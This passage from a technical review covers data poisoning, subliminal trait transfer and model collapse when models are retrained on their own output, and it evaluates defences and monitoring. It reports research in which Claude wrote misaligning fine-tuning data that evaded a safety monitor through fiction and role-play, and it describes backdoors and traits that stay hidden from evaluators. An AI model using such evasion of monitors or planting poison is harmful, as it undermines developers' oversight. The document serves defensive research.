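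There may be exceptions. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which traits passed between different model architectures through ordinary language instead of numbers.

### Is it an artefact of low-rank training?

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way of fine-tuning. The developer leaves the original weights $W_0$ unchanged and learns a correction that is the product of two much smaller matrices:

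$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction can be, and $\alpha$ sets its size. Full fine-tuning instead changes all the weights.

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. AI research agents in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) also found that an intermediate rank worked best.

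The trait also depended on the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). At rank 32, students trained on data from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt was the same as in training. Without a system prompt, they did so in 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%. On this view, subliminal learning is not a reliable way to pass on behaviour.

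Blank and colleagues also failed to produce subliminal learning with full fine-tuning, in three models, but they interpreted the result differently. They found that the underlying shift in activations can still pass to the student, but more weakly and less consistently, so the trait may be too faint to show up in behaviour. The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, also mattered in their experiments. Training with Adam, which scales the step for each parameter separately, transmitted the trait, whereas training with plain gradient descent did not, even though both fitted the training data about equally well.

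One experiment, by Clarke and colleagues, is a direct counterexample to the claim that LoRA is necessary. Gemma 3 learned to answer Michael in German with full fine-tuning, as well as with LoRA at every tested rank from 1 to 64. But in most of the full fine-tuning runs, the German disappeared later in training.

The evidence supports Nief and colleagues' claim that the effect is fragile, but "artefact" goes too far if it means that the effect can't occur without LoRA. Full fine-tuning seems safer, though the tests cover only small models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in models from OpenAI, which does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. LoRA is also widely used, so an artefact of LoRA could still affect many real systems.

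### Ten generations of owls

Xie and Hu suggested investigating whether such traits persist over several rounds, and Vo and colleagues have now tested this. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, then used each to start a chain of ten further models. Every new model was a fresh copy of the original Qwen2.5-7B, trained with LoRA only on its predecessor's filtered number sequences. This is a replacement loop with a single injection and no external data.

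The three starting models mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate dropped to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first generation, the rate fell by a relative 10% or so per generation on average, enough to halve it in six or seven generations. The losses became smaller over time, but ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait would disappear or level off.

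Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because most of the starting model's output passed the filter, so these rates may not be typical. In another chain, the starting model mostly wrote text instead of numbers. Little of its output passed the filter, and the trait did not reach its successors.

The models had also inherited more than their behaviour showed. Without the system prompt used in training, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, although their activations were still shifted in the owl direction on every question. When the researchers added this shift to the original model, that model mentioned owls in 19% of answers, also without the system prompt. An assessor who checked the tenth-generation models' answers only without the training prompt would have wrongly concluded that the trait was gone.

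The chains contained no clean data. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment without a trigger in which transmission almost stopped when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. In their own experiments with a trigger, clean data strengthened transmission. Mixing clean data into the loop might therefore remove a general preference for owls while strengthening one that appears only for certain users. Nobody has tested this over several rounds.

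Repeated training can occasionally amplify a trait when the text expresses it openly. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) repeatedly trained four language models on their own documents to see whether traits such as misalignment or a blissful tone would grow. The trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. In some of these cases, the growth disappeared when the researchers increased the number of samples from 30 to 50, which suggests it came from quirks of particular training runs.

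### Traits that change along the way

A student may also acquire a trait that is similar to the teacher's but not the same. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) told teachers to prefer one of 30 colours, cities or animals and measured how the student's probability of giving each answer changed. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 teacher evaluations (75%) across various settings, some other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one.

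The teacher's own answer gained the most in 25% of cases, compared with about 3% if all 30 answers had been equally likely to do so. Transfer is therefore fairly specific, with some spillover to related traits.

All of these tests cover a single round between models that started from the same checkpoint. Over several rounds, a preference for emerald could turn into a preference for green, and anyone counting only mentions of emerald would record a decline. No one has measured whether such drift continues or whether related traits settle into a stable mixture.

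### Poison that passes screening

Developers screen training data for harmful content, which also assumes that poison is recognisable. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption at Anthropic in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write fine-tuning examples meant to misalign a small research model and still get past a monitor much like the ones Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play.

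The test deliberately favoured the attacker by allowing unlimited access to the monitor, which an attacker would not normally have. It also targeted only one of several defences, and Anthropic never deployed the resulting models. But it shows that a measured poison share of zero may mean only that the monitor cannot recognise the poison. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes a related problem that requires no attacker, in which fine-tuning on answers that are appropriate in their original context makes a model misbehave in other contexts. Checking each example separately can miss this, because the harm depends on how the model generalises.

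Both studies concern a single round of fine-tuning. With repeated retraining, the effect would depend on the output the misaligned model produces for the next round. If that output is openly harmful, a monitor may catch it, even though the original poison got through. If it looks harmless but still carries the trait, as in the owl example, screening would not remove it.

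## Comparing theory, simulation and realistic retraining

Formulas and simulations help an assessor only if real models behave roughly the same way. The convergence theorem of Wang and colleagues is a good test of this, because they tried it in simulation, on an image generator, and on a language model.

### One theory tested at three levels

The theorem predicts that a retraining loop that keeps all its data and continues to receive fresh real data approaches the real distribution. The rates measured in simulation broadly agreed with the theorem.

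For the image test, Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion model on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each round used 300 images, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were real and the rest were generated by the previous model. No real image appeared in more than one round. Image quality, measured by FID, improved steadily as long as some of the data was real, but the images degenerated when none of it was.

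The main text describes 300 rounds with 150 passes over the data in each, but the appendix lists 200 rounds with 100 passes. The appendix is probably right about the number of rounds, because 300 rounds with only real data would need 90,000 images. MNIST has 60,000 training images, exactly enough for 200 rounds.

The language test used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has about 125 million parameters. In each of 50 rounds, the researchers fine-tuned it once on 1,024 blocks of 1,024 tokens, or about a million tokens. Blocks of real text from Wikipedia articles made up 0%, 10% or 100% of the data. They measured the model's perplexity (its uncertainty about the next token) on other Wikipedia text and the proportion of distinct words and short phrases in its output.

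Without real data, variety fell almost to zero and perplexity kept rising. With 10% real data, variety held up and perplexity was still falling at the end.

Both runs support the predicted direction, but neither can confirm the rate. Measuring a rate of convergence requires knowing the distance between the model's output and the true distribution, and nobody knows the true distribution of handwritten digits or encyclopedia articles. FID and perplexity are indirect substitutes that need not shrink at the rate the theorem gives. The language model had also learned English before the loop began, so its perplexity may have improved partly because it adapted to Wikipedia's style.

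Getting the direction of the effect right is an easy test to pass, because the mixing recursion and the earlier experiments on collapse also suggest that some fresh real data is much better than none. A more demanding test would be to find the point at which additional real data stops speeding up convergence. The language run could not have shown where this point is, because it had no real shares between 10% and 100%.

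The loops also differ from the one in the theorem, where the developer trains every new model on the whole accumulated pool. In both runs, the researchers kept the previous model's weights and trained only on the new batch. They argue that the data still accumulate through the optimiser, since each real example is used equally often. But later training can overwrite what a network learned earlier, so examples used equally often may not have equal influence.

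Neither run included an attacker. Wang and colleagues tested biased data, the closest thing to poison in their theory, only in simulation.

### How the main experiments compare

The following table covers experiments with several rounds of retraining. "Continued weights" means that each round started from the previous model.

| Experiment | Loop | Attacker | Rounds | Prediction | Result | Agreement |
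|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, simulation | Accumulation, 0–90% self-generated | None | 2,000 | Error shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-\min(1/2,\,1-s)}$ | Similar slopes | Direction and rate |
| Wang and colleagues, simulation with fading bias | Accumulation, 25–75% self-generated | Biased external data | 3,000 | Slope of 0.25 or 0.5 | Similar slopes | Direction and rate |
| Wang and colleagues, MNIST | Continued weights, 0–100% self-generated | None | 200 or 300 | Improvement if some data is real | Improved | Direction |
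| Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 | Continued weights, 0%, 90% or 100% self-generated | None | 50 | Improvement if some data is real | Improved | Direction |
| Wei and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | Replacement with selection | Flips 20% of preference labels by optimisation | Multiple | Users' reward can fall | Fell continuously | Direction |
| Bohacek and Farid, faces | Mixing, 3.3% self-generated | None | 5 | Flaws die out | Severe distortion | None |
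| *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, ordinary poison | Apparently replacement | One injection | 4 | Poison fades | Dropped sharply | Direction |
| *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, embedded poison | Apparently replacement | One injection | 4 | Poison persists or grows | Stable or rising | Direction |
| Vo and colleagues, owl preference | Replacement | One injection, invisible in the data | 10 | No effect | Owls in 56% of answers after one round, 21% after ten | None |

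Observed rates matched the predicted ones only in the simulations, where the researchers could choose generators that fit the assumptions. In the two outright failures, the harm spread through routes the recursion doesn't include. The damage to the faces probably built up in the model's parameters, and the preference for owls passed through number sequences that looked harmless.

None of the language-model experiments combines an attacker, clean external data and several rounds of retraining. Anyone assessing a language model that is repeatedly retrained on a mix of its own output and clean external data therefore has to rely on predictions that nobody has tested directly.

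### Copying frequencies, generalising and memorising

Most simulations assume that a model reproduces every frequency in its training data. Real diffusion models can instead generalise, making new pictures that resemble the training set as a whole, or memorise, making near-copies of individual training pictures.

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* tracked the shift from generating new images to copying training images in a replacement loop on CIFAR-10, with each model trained from scratch. The researchers measured the distance between each generated image and the most similar training image, then used the average to gauge how new the model's output was. In a loop that began with 32,768 images, early models produced new images, but after several rounds the models could only copy. The average distance fell almost exponentially, and faster with smaller datasets. With 1,024 images, the model was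 copying from the first round.

The researchers link this to a loss of variety in the training data. The generated pictures gathered in many tight clusters, so the typical distance from a picture to its nearest neighbour became very small within about ten rounds. The overall variance hardly changed because the clusters stayed far apart. An entropy estimate based on the nearest-neighbour distances correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of the inventiveness score, while variance was a much weaker predictor. Models also became less inventive under accumulation, but those loops ran for fewer than ten rounds, too few to show whether the decline would stop.

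A model that memorises behaves much like the resampling simulation. Under pure resampling, only about 16% of the original pictures would still have copies after ten rounds, so a single poisoned picture would probably be gone. The loops with the smallest datasets looked similar. Their pictures stayed sharp, but duplicates appeared and parts of the original collection vanished.

A model that generalises can make flaws rarer or more common than resampling would. It may smooth away a rare flaw, or it may add a planted pattern to pictures that never had it, as Pan and colleagues found with garbage trucks. In their tests, when 1% of the training data was poisoned, most of the extra pictures with the pattern showed the requested object. At 10%, pictures of the wrong object were more common. Planting the pattern in pictures that were repeated in the training data made both the copying and the damage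 worse.

A scaled-down test is therefore biased towards copying. If an assessor uses a thousand pictures to test a system that trains on millions, the test will probably overstate how faithfully individual poisoned pictures persist and may miss a pattern's ability to spread to new pictures. A large loop may also drift towards copying, so a carry-over ratio measured in the first round can become outdated.

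### Free sampling and prompted generation

In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, the choice of prompts kept $\rho$ at or below 0.55 for ordinary poison, but $\rho$ reached 44 for poison embedded in unrelated answers. A simulation with $\rho = 1$ would overstate the spread of ordinary poison and greatly understate the spread of embedded poison.

Counting poisoned text can also give a misleading picture of how well an attack will work. One variant of the attack combined ordinary and embedded examples. It worked well on the first model and spread through that model's output, but the researchers caution that this does not guarantee a high success rate on the next model. An assessor should therefore test the next model's behaviour as well as its training data.

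The way a model chooses among possible outputs also affects whether its training data becomes more skewed. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) give the example of pictures of female health workers that don't reveal whether the person is a doctor or a nurse. Suppose two thirds of them are labelled "nurse". A model that always picks the most likely label will call them all nurses and make the next training set more skewed, while one that samples labels according to their probabilities will keep the share at two thirds.

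The same contrast appeared in generated text. Toxicity and repetition both grew when models trained on their own output, but the loops were much more stable with sampling than with beam search, which looks for the most probable text. Like a low sampling temperature, beam search should suppress rare poison and amplify poison that is already common.

Even the GPT-2 run restricted sampling. At each step, the software considered only the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability, and it penalised repetition. A poisoned token with a 1% chance of appearing could therefore be excluded every time. A simulation without these restrictions would overstate how well such poison survives.

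### Many options and few

The large-$K$ limit overstates how easily attackers gain a foothold, as the example with two kinds of picture showed, and also how fast they advance. Suppose users prefer A by 1, attackers prefer B by 3, and attackers make 40% of the selections. If B starts at 1% of the output, it passes one half in the fifth round under the large-$K$ rule, but takes about 56 rounds with two pictures per screen. The final damage is still greater with two pictures, because B takes over completely. A simulation with too many options can therefore overstate the damage in the next few rounds and understate it in the long run.

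Wei and Zhang acknowledge two further simplifications. Their theory assumes that each round of training finds the best possible fit to the selected data, and their experiments fix the fraction of label flips that succeed, which a real attacker might not know.

### Fresh and continued weights

A rough way to include the influence of old data on continued weights is to let $M(t)$ be the poisoned fraction of everything that has shaped the model, and to give each new batch a weight of $\eta$:

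$$M(t+1) = (1-\eta)\,M(t) + \eta\,\bigl(\varepsilon + s\rho\,M(t)\bigr).$$

This is the recursion for mixing with fresh weights when $\eta = 1$, and for accumulation when $\eta = 1/(t+1)$. A model that continues from its previous weights, with the same training settings every round, is probably better described by a constant $\eta$ below 1.

After a single injection, the poisoned fraction shrinks by a proportion $\eta(1-s\rho)$ each round. At $s = 0.9$ and $\rho = 1$, this rate is 10% with fresh weights ($\eta = 1$) and 2% with $\eta = 0.2$. In an accumulating loop, the rate drops to 0.2% by round 50 and keeps falling. If the real loop continues from old weights, a simulation of mixing that starts from fresh weights therefore underestimates how long poison lasts, while a simulation of accumulation overestimates it, at least after many rounds. Under a continuing attack, all three loops approach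 the same limit, $\varepsilon/(1-s\rho)$, at different speeds.

The constant $\eta$ is another reason the MNIST and GPT-2 runs could not confirm the predicted rate. It makes early errors shrink by a fixed fraction each round rather than as a power of $t$. Recent batches also always carry the same weight, so their sampling errors never average out completely.

Neural networks don't blend old and new data as neatly as the formula does. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes language models whose training continued on data containing false facts. At first the models produced fluent, logical arguments for the false answers. Later their output became repetitive, but the false answers remained. A single $\eta$ can't describe both changes, or the backdoors that Sanderson and colleagues reactivated after clean training had seemingly removed them.

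### Thousands of rounds and a handful

Simulations often run for thousands of rounds, but a developer may retrain a model only five or ten times. Long-run results can therefore overstate the effect of a continuing attack. In the mixing example with $s = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and perfect copying, poison makes up 4.1% of the data by the fifth round and eventually approaches 10%. For a single injection, long-run results understate the risk, because poison that will eventually disappear may still be common when the developer stops retraining.

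Short tests on real models can miss failures that appear late, as the support vector machine's did in the anomaly-detection experiments.

The shape of the decline is also hard to judge from a few rounds. Suppose half of the original poison is left in round 5. If the same fraction disappears every round, 0.02% will be left in round 50. But an accumulating loop with $s\rho = 0.5$ also has about half left in round 5, and it will still have 16% in round 50. In round 3, the first loop has 71% left and the accumulating loop has 63%, a difference that noisy measurements could easily miss. An assessor therefore needs to know how the loop assembles its data, because the first few results aren't enough to infer it.

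### Checking whether a toy result carries over

Taori and Hashimoto provide a model for such a check, which is to measure the error of one round and use it to predict the whole loop. They study accumulation, with $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the model in each round. Let $\delta$ be the largest gap between the bias in the training data and the bias in the model's output. If that limit holds for every set of labels that the same inputs could have, the total amplification never exceeds

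$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta = \frac{\delta}{1-s}.$$

At $s = 0.9$, a gap of one percentage point can grow to at most ten. The formula worked reasonably well as a warning of instability. On CIFAR images with uneven class sizes, the loop was stable, as the theory predicted. In a task of labelling people's roles in photographs, the first model already had a large gap, and retraining amplified gender bias considerably.

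For poison, however, the gap may depend on how much poison there is. If $\rho = 1.5$ and $s = 0.9$, then $s\rho$ is 1.35, so the poison keeps spreading and the gap widens with it. When 1% of the data is poisoned, the gap is only half a point, which would wrongly suggest at most five points of growth. An assessor who measures the gap in one round must therefore also check whether it has changed in the next.

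A practical test has five steps:

1. Write down exactly what the toy result predicts, including the type of poison and the number of rounds.
2. Plant a harmless, easily recognised marker in a private copy of the real pipeline. Keep the real prompts, sampling settings, filters, number of options and starting weights, and run a second copy without the marker as a control.
3. Measure $\rho$ after all filtering and selection.
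4. Predict how often the next model will produce the marker, with a margin for chance, before training that model.
5. Run the round and compare. If the prediction fails, work out which assumption was wrong and test the corrected version on another round.

In this invented example, a developer retrains a customer-service chatbot from the same clean checkpoint every round. Of the 100,000 training examples, the previous model wrote 60,000 and the other 40,000 are fresh external ones, so $s = 0.6$. A simulation that assumes perfect copying predicts that poison from a single injection will fall by 40% per round.

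To test this, the assessor adds 2,000 answers about refunds to the first round's data, all containing a harmless made-up phrase. Of the prompts and the other external examples, 0.5% each are about refunds, so the model answers 300 refund questions per round, and the external data include 200 clean answers about refunds.

The first model uses the phrase in 240 of its 60,000 answers, or 0.4%. Its training data had a poison share of 2%, so $\rho$ is 0.2. Perfect copying would have produced 1,200 poisoned answers.

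The second training set contains those 240 answers, a poison share of 0.24%. If $\rho$ stays at 0.2, the second model should use the phrase only about 29 times. But the assessor also considers the possibility that the model copies frequencies within each topic. The second training set has 500 answers about refunds, and 48% of them contain the phrase. In that case, the second model should use it in 48% of its 300 answers about refunds, which is 144, give or take about 17.

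The actual count is 151 poisoned answers out of 500, which rules out a constant $\rho$ of 0.2 and fits the assumption about topics. The assessor then repeats the calculation from this count and predicts 91 poisoned answers for the third model, compared with an actual count of 88.

The simulation correctly predicted the rate of decline, as the counts fell from 240 to 151 to 88, or by about 40% each round. However, it would have overestimated the amount of poison about fivefold in every round. An assessor who had measured $\rho$ only once would have wrongly expected the poison to fall by 88% per round. The overall share is also a poor guide to what customers see, because the third model uses the phrase in only 0.15% of its answers but in 29% of those about refunds.

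The margin of 17 accounts only for random variation in the generated answers. Retraining the same model with a different random seed could change the count further, so the assessor should repeat each round several times if the budget allows. The result also applies only to this pipeline and this kind of poison. For example, if the developer starts collecting prompts from users, refunds might become a more common topic, and the assessor would have to measure $\rho$ again. A backdoor would require a separate test with prompts that contain the trigger, because the count from ordinary prompts could be zero while the backdoor still works.

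## Protecting and monitoring a retraining loop

A developer can limit poison by lowering the poison share $\varepsilon$, the self-generated share $s$, the malicious selector share $\varphi$ or the carry-over ratio $\rho$. Researchers have tested most defences either without an attacker or for only one round, so the effect of these defences on poison over many rounds is mostly predicted from the recursions given earlier.

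### Recording where the data came from

A provenance record lists where each item came from, when the developer collected it and which checks it passed. For a generated item, it should also include the model version and the prompt. The developer can use the record to exclude untrusted sources, which lowers $\varepsilon$. This fails when an attacker poisons a trusted source, for example by editing a page on a reputable site, because the record still accurately lists a source the developer trusts.

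The developer also needs trusted reference data, kept outside the loop, to calibrate detectors and to rebuild the model after an attack. Text from before generative models became common contains none of their output, though it can contain older poison. The developer cannot always keep such data. He, Xu and Cheng (2025) point out in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* that Californian privacy law lets users ask a platform to keep their personal information for only a limited time. If the loop also trains on the reference data, attackers have a reason to target them, because these data can steer the loop when users' tastes change.

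### Screening external data for poison

Screening removes suspicious items before training, so it also lowers $\varepsilon$. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* tests a simple detector for poison embedded in ordinary text. A language model measures how surprising each token is, and the detector averages this over a short sliding window. It flags a sample if the average jumps, as it might where someone pasted in an unrelated sentence.

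With a window of three tokens, the detector caught 87.2% of poisoned samples when the poison was in a random position. When the attacker chose the position carefully and blended the poison into the surrounding text, it caught only 29.2%. In both cases it also flagged 13.6% of clean samples.

The published precision figures, the percentages of flagged samples that were poisoned, are 87% and 68%, which imply that half the test samples were poisoned. In the attacks, only 2% of the training data was poisoned, so false alarms matter far more. Out of 10,000 samples, 200 would be poisoned and 9,800 clean, and the detector would flag about 1,333 of the clean ones.

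| Poison | Poisoned samples caught | Flagged samples that are poisoned | Poison share after deleting everything flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random position | 174 of 200 | 11.6% | 0.30% |
| Blended into the text | 58 of 200 | 4.2% | 1.64% |

Deleting the flagged samples would remove over an eighth of the clean data and reduce the share of blended poison only from 2% to 1.64%. People could review the flagged samples instead, but they would have to read about 24 to find a poisoned one. A seven-token window reduces false alarms to 4.8%, but it catches only 11.6% of the blended poison.

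The comparison looks no better if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found. If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, an attacker would need to mix in about 353 to get 250 past this detector.

### Detecting synthetic text

Detectors of synthetic text lower $s$ by finding generated items in scraped data. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score whole collections of text, or large pieces of them, using three statistics: the variety of the vocabulary, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. If $f$ is the list of these statistics, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are their average and covariance in clean reference text, the score is

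$$\sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}.$$

This is the distance from typical clean text, adjusted for how much each statistic normally varies and for correlations between them.

The tool's false-positive rate depended heavily on calibration. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean text, the tool flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic documents. Setting the threshold on a separate clean sample brought the rate to 4–7% in all six domains. However, most of these documents came from templates, and vocabulary alone ranked the contaminated collections slightly better than the combined score.

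In a small test of pruning, Myakala and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring pieces and fine-tuned a model on the rest. Deleting up to 60% didn't affect how well the model recalled eight invented facts, but recall fell at 75% because the tool had begun to delete the facts. Pruning never improved recall, since the synthetic text hadn't harmed it. None of the synthetic text came from repeated retraining. The tool's developers also assume that there is no attacker, and they warn that someone who knows the three statistics could evade the tool.

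Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested a detector in a retraining loop. They trained ten generations of two small language models on mixtures in which human text made up a third or a half. The detector estimated how likely each text was to be synthetic, and they resampled the data to favour texts that looked human. The final models had 1.5% to 26% lower perplexity than models trained on the unfiltered mixture. But the detector's accuracy dropped from 95% to 86% on unfamiliar subjects and an unfamiliar generator.

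Filtering out generated pictures helps against collapse but can increase the share of poison. In the loop with 900 generated and 100 external pictures per round, 10 of the external pictures come from the attacker. If a detector removes 90% of the generated pictures and none of the external ones, those 10 are among 190 pictures instead of 1,000. The generated share $s$ falls from 90% to 47%, but the poisoned share $\varepsilon$ rises from 1% to 5.3%. A detector that tends to keep human-looking data would also tend to keep handmade poison.

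### Weighting real against generated data

A developer can give generated data less weight in training instead of deleting it. He et al. study loops in which each round combines new real data with data generated by the latest model. They find that pooling the two without weighting is always worse than using the best weights, and can be much worse if most of the data is generated.

The reason is easy to see when the model only estimates an average. Suppose there are $k$ generated examples for every real one, and the estimate gives the real data a total weight of $w$. Let $V$ be the long-run variance of the estimate, divided by what the real batch alone would give. The generated data add their own sampling noise, $1/k$, to the previous estimate's variance, so

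$$V = w^2 + (1-w)^2\left(V + \frac{1}{k}\right).$$

Solving for $V$ and minimising it gives $kw^2 + w = 1$. With equal amounts of real and generated data, the best weight for the real data is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. At $s = 0.9$ ($k = 9$), it is 0.28, although real data make up 10% of the examples. The variance is then 28% of what the real batch alone would give, compared with 53% for simple pooling.

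He and colleagues assume that the real data are clean. If they aren't, putting more weight on external data also puts more weight on the attacker's contribution. The table below applies the mixing recursion to the loop above and measures poison as a share of total training weight.

| Defence | Poison from a single injection, $\rho = 1$ | Long-run poison under a continuing attack, $\rho = 1$ | Long-run poison under a continuing attack, $\rho = 0.05$ |
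|---|---|---|---|
| None | falls by 10% each round | 10% | 1.05% |
| Source checks replace half the poison with clean data | falls by 10% each round | 5% | 0.52% |
| Detector removes 90% of generated data | falls by 53% each round | 10% | 5.4% |
| External data get 28% of the weight | falls by 28% each round | 10% | 2.9% |

Detection and weighting help the loop recover from a past attack. They don't reduce the long-run effect of a continuing attack. When the model rarely reproduces the poison, they increase that effect, because they remove clean generated data that would have diluted the poison.

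### Verifying generated samples

A verifier checks generated samples and rejects bad ones. It lowers $\rho$ if it rejects poisoned samples more often than clean ones.

How good must it be? Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, study a simple classifier trained on examples whose labels come from another model. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the labels is wrong, and the verifier keeps a fraction $g$ of the correct examples and $h$ of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, the new classifier is perfectly accurate if

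$$p < \frac{g}{g+h},$$

and gets everything wrong above this limit. The condition is the same as $(1-p)g > ph$, which means that correct examples outnumber wrong ones after filtering. A verifier that keeps 90% of the correct examples and 30% of the wrong ones can therefore cope with an error rate of up to 75%.

This result doesn't extend to backdoors, because correct answers to ordinary prompts can't offset wrong answers that appear only when a trigger is present.

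Feng and colleagues also tested verification on a small network that computes the eigenvalues of a matrix. New networks trained on its unverified answers did worse than the original, even with 50 times as many examples. Keeping only the answers that a perfect checker accepted nearly doubled the accuracy. In a second test, they trained Llama 2 on its own news summaries. Llama 3 wrote better summaries, but using it to select the training data worked only about as well as random selection. Using Llama 2 itself worked better, so a stronger model is not always a better verifier. However, self-selection is risky after an attack because it keeps the text that is most predictable to the model, and for a poisoned model that may include the poison.

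Over many rounds, the verifier's own errors carry over into the model. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove for linear regression that the model eventually converges to the verifier's estimate. Each round, the filter rejects the answers furthest from that estimate, which pulls the next model towards it. Making the filter stricter changes how fast the model converges, but it still converges to the same estimate.

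In an image experiment by Yi and colleagues, a generator that started with only 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds until its output looked comparable to that of a model trained on all 60,000. But they predict that such gains will level off or even reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models trained on answers filtered by a reward model. When the amount of data stayed the same each round, performance improved and then declined.

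An attacker who poisons the verifier could redirect the whole loop without altering any other data, so the developer should train the verifier on trusted data and never update it on the loop's output.

A weak filter also can't stop poison that spreads strongly. Suppose embedded poison makes up 2% of the training data but appears in half of the generated answers, as in many of the earlier tests. If the perplexity detector worked as well on generated answers as it did on the original samples, it would reduce the poison from 50% to 13% if the insertions were crude, and to 45% if the attacker had blended them in. Either way, the next model would train on a far higher share of poison than the last one did.

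### Removing unusual selectors

When people choose the outputs, a developer can try to lower $\varphi$ by discarding selections that look abnormal. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* warns that this may also remove the genuine preferences of minority groups. The paper's attack is also designed to look normal.

The earlier example with two kinds of picture shows how much harm filtering can do. Suppose most users prefer A by 1, an honest minority of 10% prefers B by 3, and attackers with the same preference as the minority make another 5% of the selections. For large $K$, the loop settles at 19% B, compared with 11% without the attackers. A filter that removes everyone who consistently prefers B stops the attack, but B then disappears, and the minority loses more from this than the majority would have lost from the attack.

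Limiting how many selections each account can contribute may be safer, since it restricts attackers without requiring anyone to judge users' tastes. The limit fails if attackers can open many accounts. Adding real data can't replace it, because real data doesn't restore what users prefer.

### Certified bounds on what an attacker can do

Most defences are tested against particular attacks, so a new attack may defeat them. A certified bound is a proven upper limit on the damage from any attack that satisfies its assumptions. The bound changes none of the four quantities. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) derives such bounds for attackers who watch the model learn and adapt their poison to it.

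In their setting, a model learns from one example at a time. With a fixed probability $\varepsilon$, the attacker supplies that example and can choose anything within a permitted set. All other examples come from a fixed clean distribution. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the damage when the model has parameters $\theta$, and let $\theta'$ be the parameters after the next update. Then for any function $\lambda$, the long-run average damage is at most

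$$\max_{\theta,\,z}\;\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] + \ell(\theta) - \lambda(\theta)\Bigr\},$$

where $z$ is the attacker's example. (If no maximum exists, the smallest upper bound takes its place.) In the long run, the distribution of the parameters stops changing, so $\lambda(\theta')$ and $\lambda(\theta)$ have the same average and cancel out. That leaves the average damage, which cannot exceed the maximum. Every choice of $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, and the difficulty lies in finding one that gives a useful number.

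For example, suppose a model estimates an average by moving a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards each new value. Clean values average 0, and the attacker can use values up to $R$. The attacker wants a high estimate, so the damage is the estimate itself. Choosing $\lambda(\theta) = \theta/\eta$ makes the expression in braces equal to $\varepsilon z$, so the bound is $\varepsilon R$. If the attacker supplies 5% of the values and $R = 3$, no strategy can raise the long-run average estimate above 0.15.

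Bose and colleagues computed bounds on the damage from poisoning for estimating averages, for linear classifiers that distinguish two kinds of image, and for a linear reward model that scores the helpfulness and correctness of text. In the image tests, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, every attack they tried did less damage than the bound. They also used the bounds to choose training settings that make a model harder to poison.

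The certified defenses do not yet cover deep networks. They also assume that clean data comes from a fixed distribution, but in a retraining loop each new model changes the data. A developer might still be able to certify a small reward model used for selection, but the guarantee would no longer hold once the outputs that the reward model learns from changed.

### What to log each round

In every round, the developer should record the number of generated and external items from each source, not just their share, and how many items each filter removed. The tool from Myakala and colleagues also records each screening decision, including the threshold, the exact reference sample, the scoring models and the role of the person who approved the decision.

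The developer should test every new model on the same probe prompts, which must never enter the training data. The prompts should cover sensitive topics and likely triggers in different positions, and should be run both with and without the system prompt used in training, since the owl preference seemed to vanish without that system prompt. The developer should save the full answers as well as the scores, so they can search old answers for signs of a newly discovered attack. Confirming a small change takes many answers. With 1,000 answers per model, a rise from 2% to 4% is only about 2.6 times its standard error.

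Class or topic proportions can reveal manipulated selection even when quality looks normal. But in a sample of 1,000 pictures, a class with a true share of 10% will often measure between 8% and 12%. If its share grows by 8% per round, the first increase, from 10% to 10.8%, is too small to detect in such a sample. After five rounds the share reaches about 14.7%, which is clearly above the original 10%. The developer should therefore compare each model with a trusted early version as well as with its predecessor. If the developer tracks 100 topics and each topic's alarm goes off by chance 5% of the time, there will be about five false alarms per round, so each topic needs a stricter threshold.

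The developer can also train a comparison model without the latest generated data, using the same external data and starting parameters. If only the main model shows the unwanted behavior, the latest generated batch is the likely cause. If both models show it, the external data, older generated data or starting parameters may be the cause. The comparison model should train for the same number of steps, and repeating both runs with different random seeds helps rule out chance. A smaller comparison model would take less compute, but it might miss traits that pass only between models with the same starting parameters.

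### When to roll back and when to retrain

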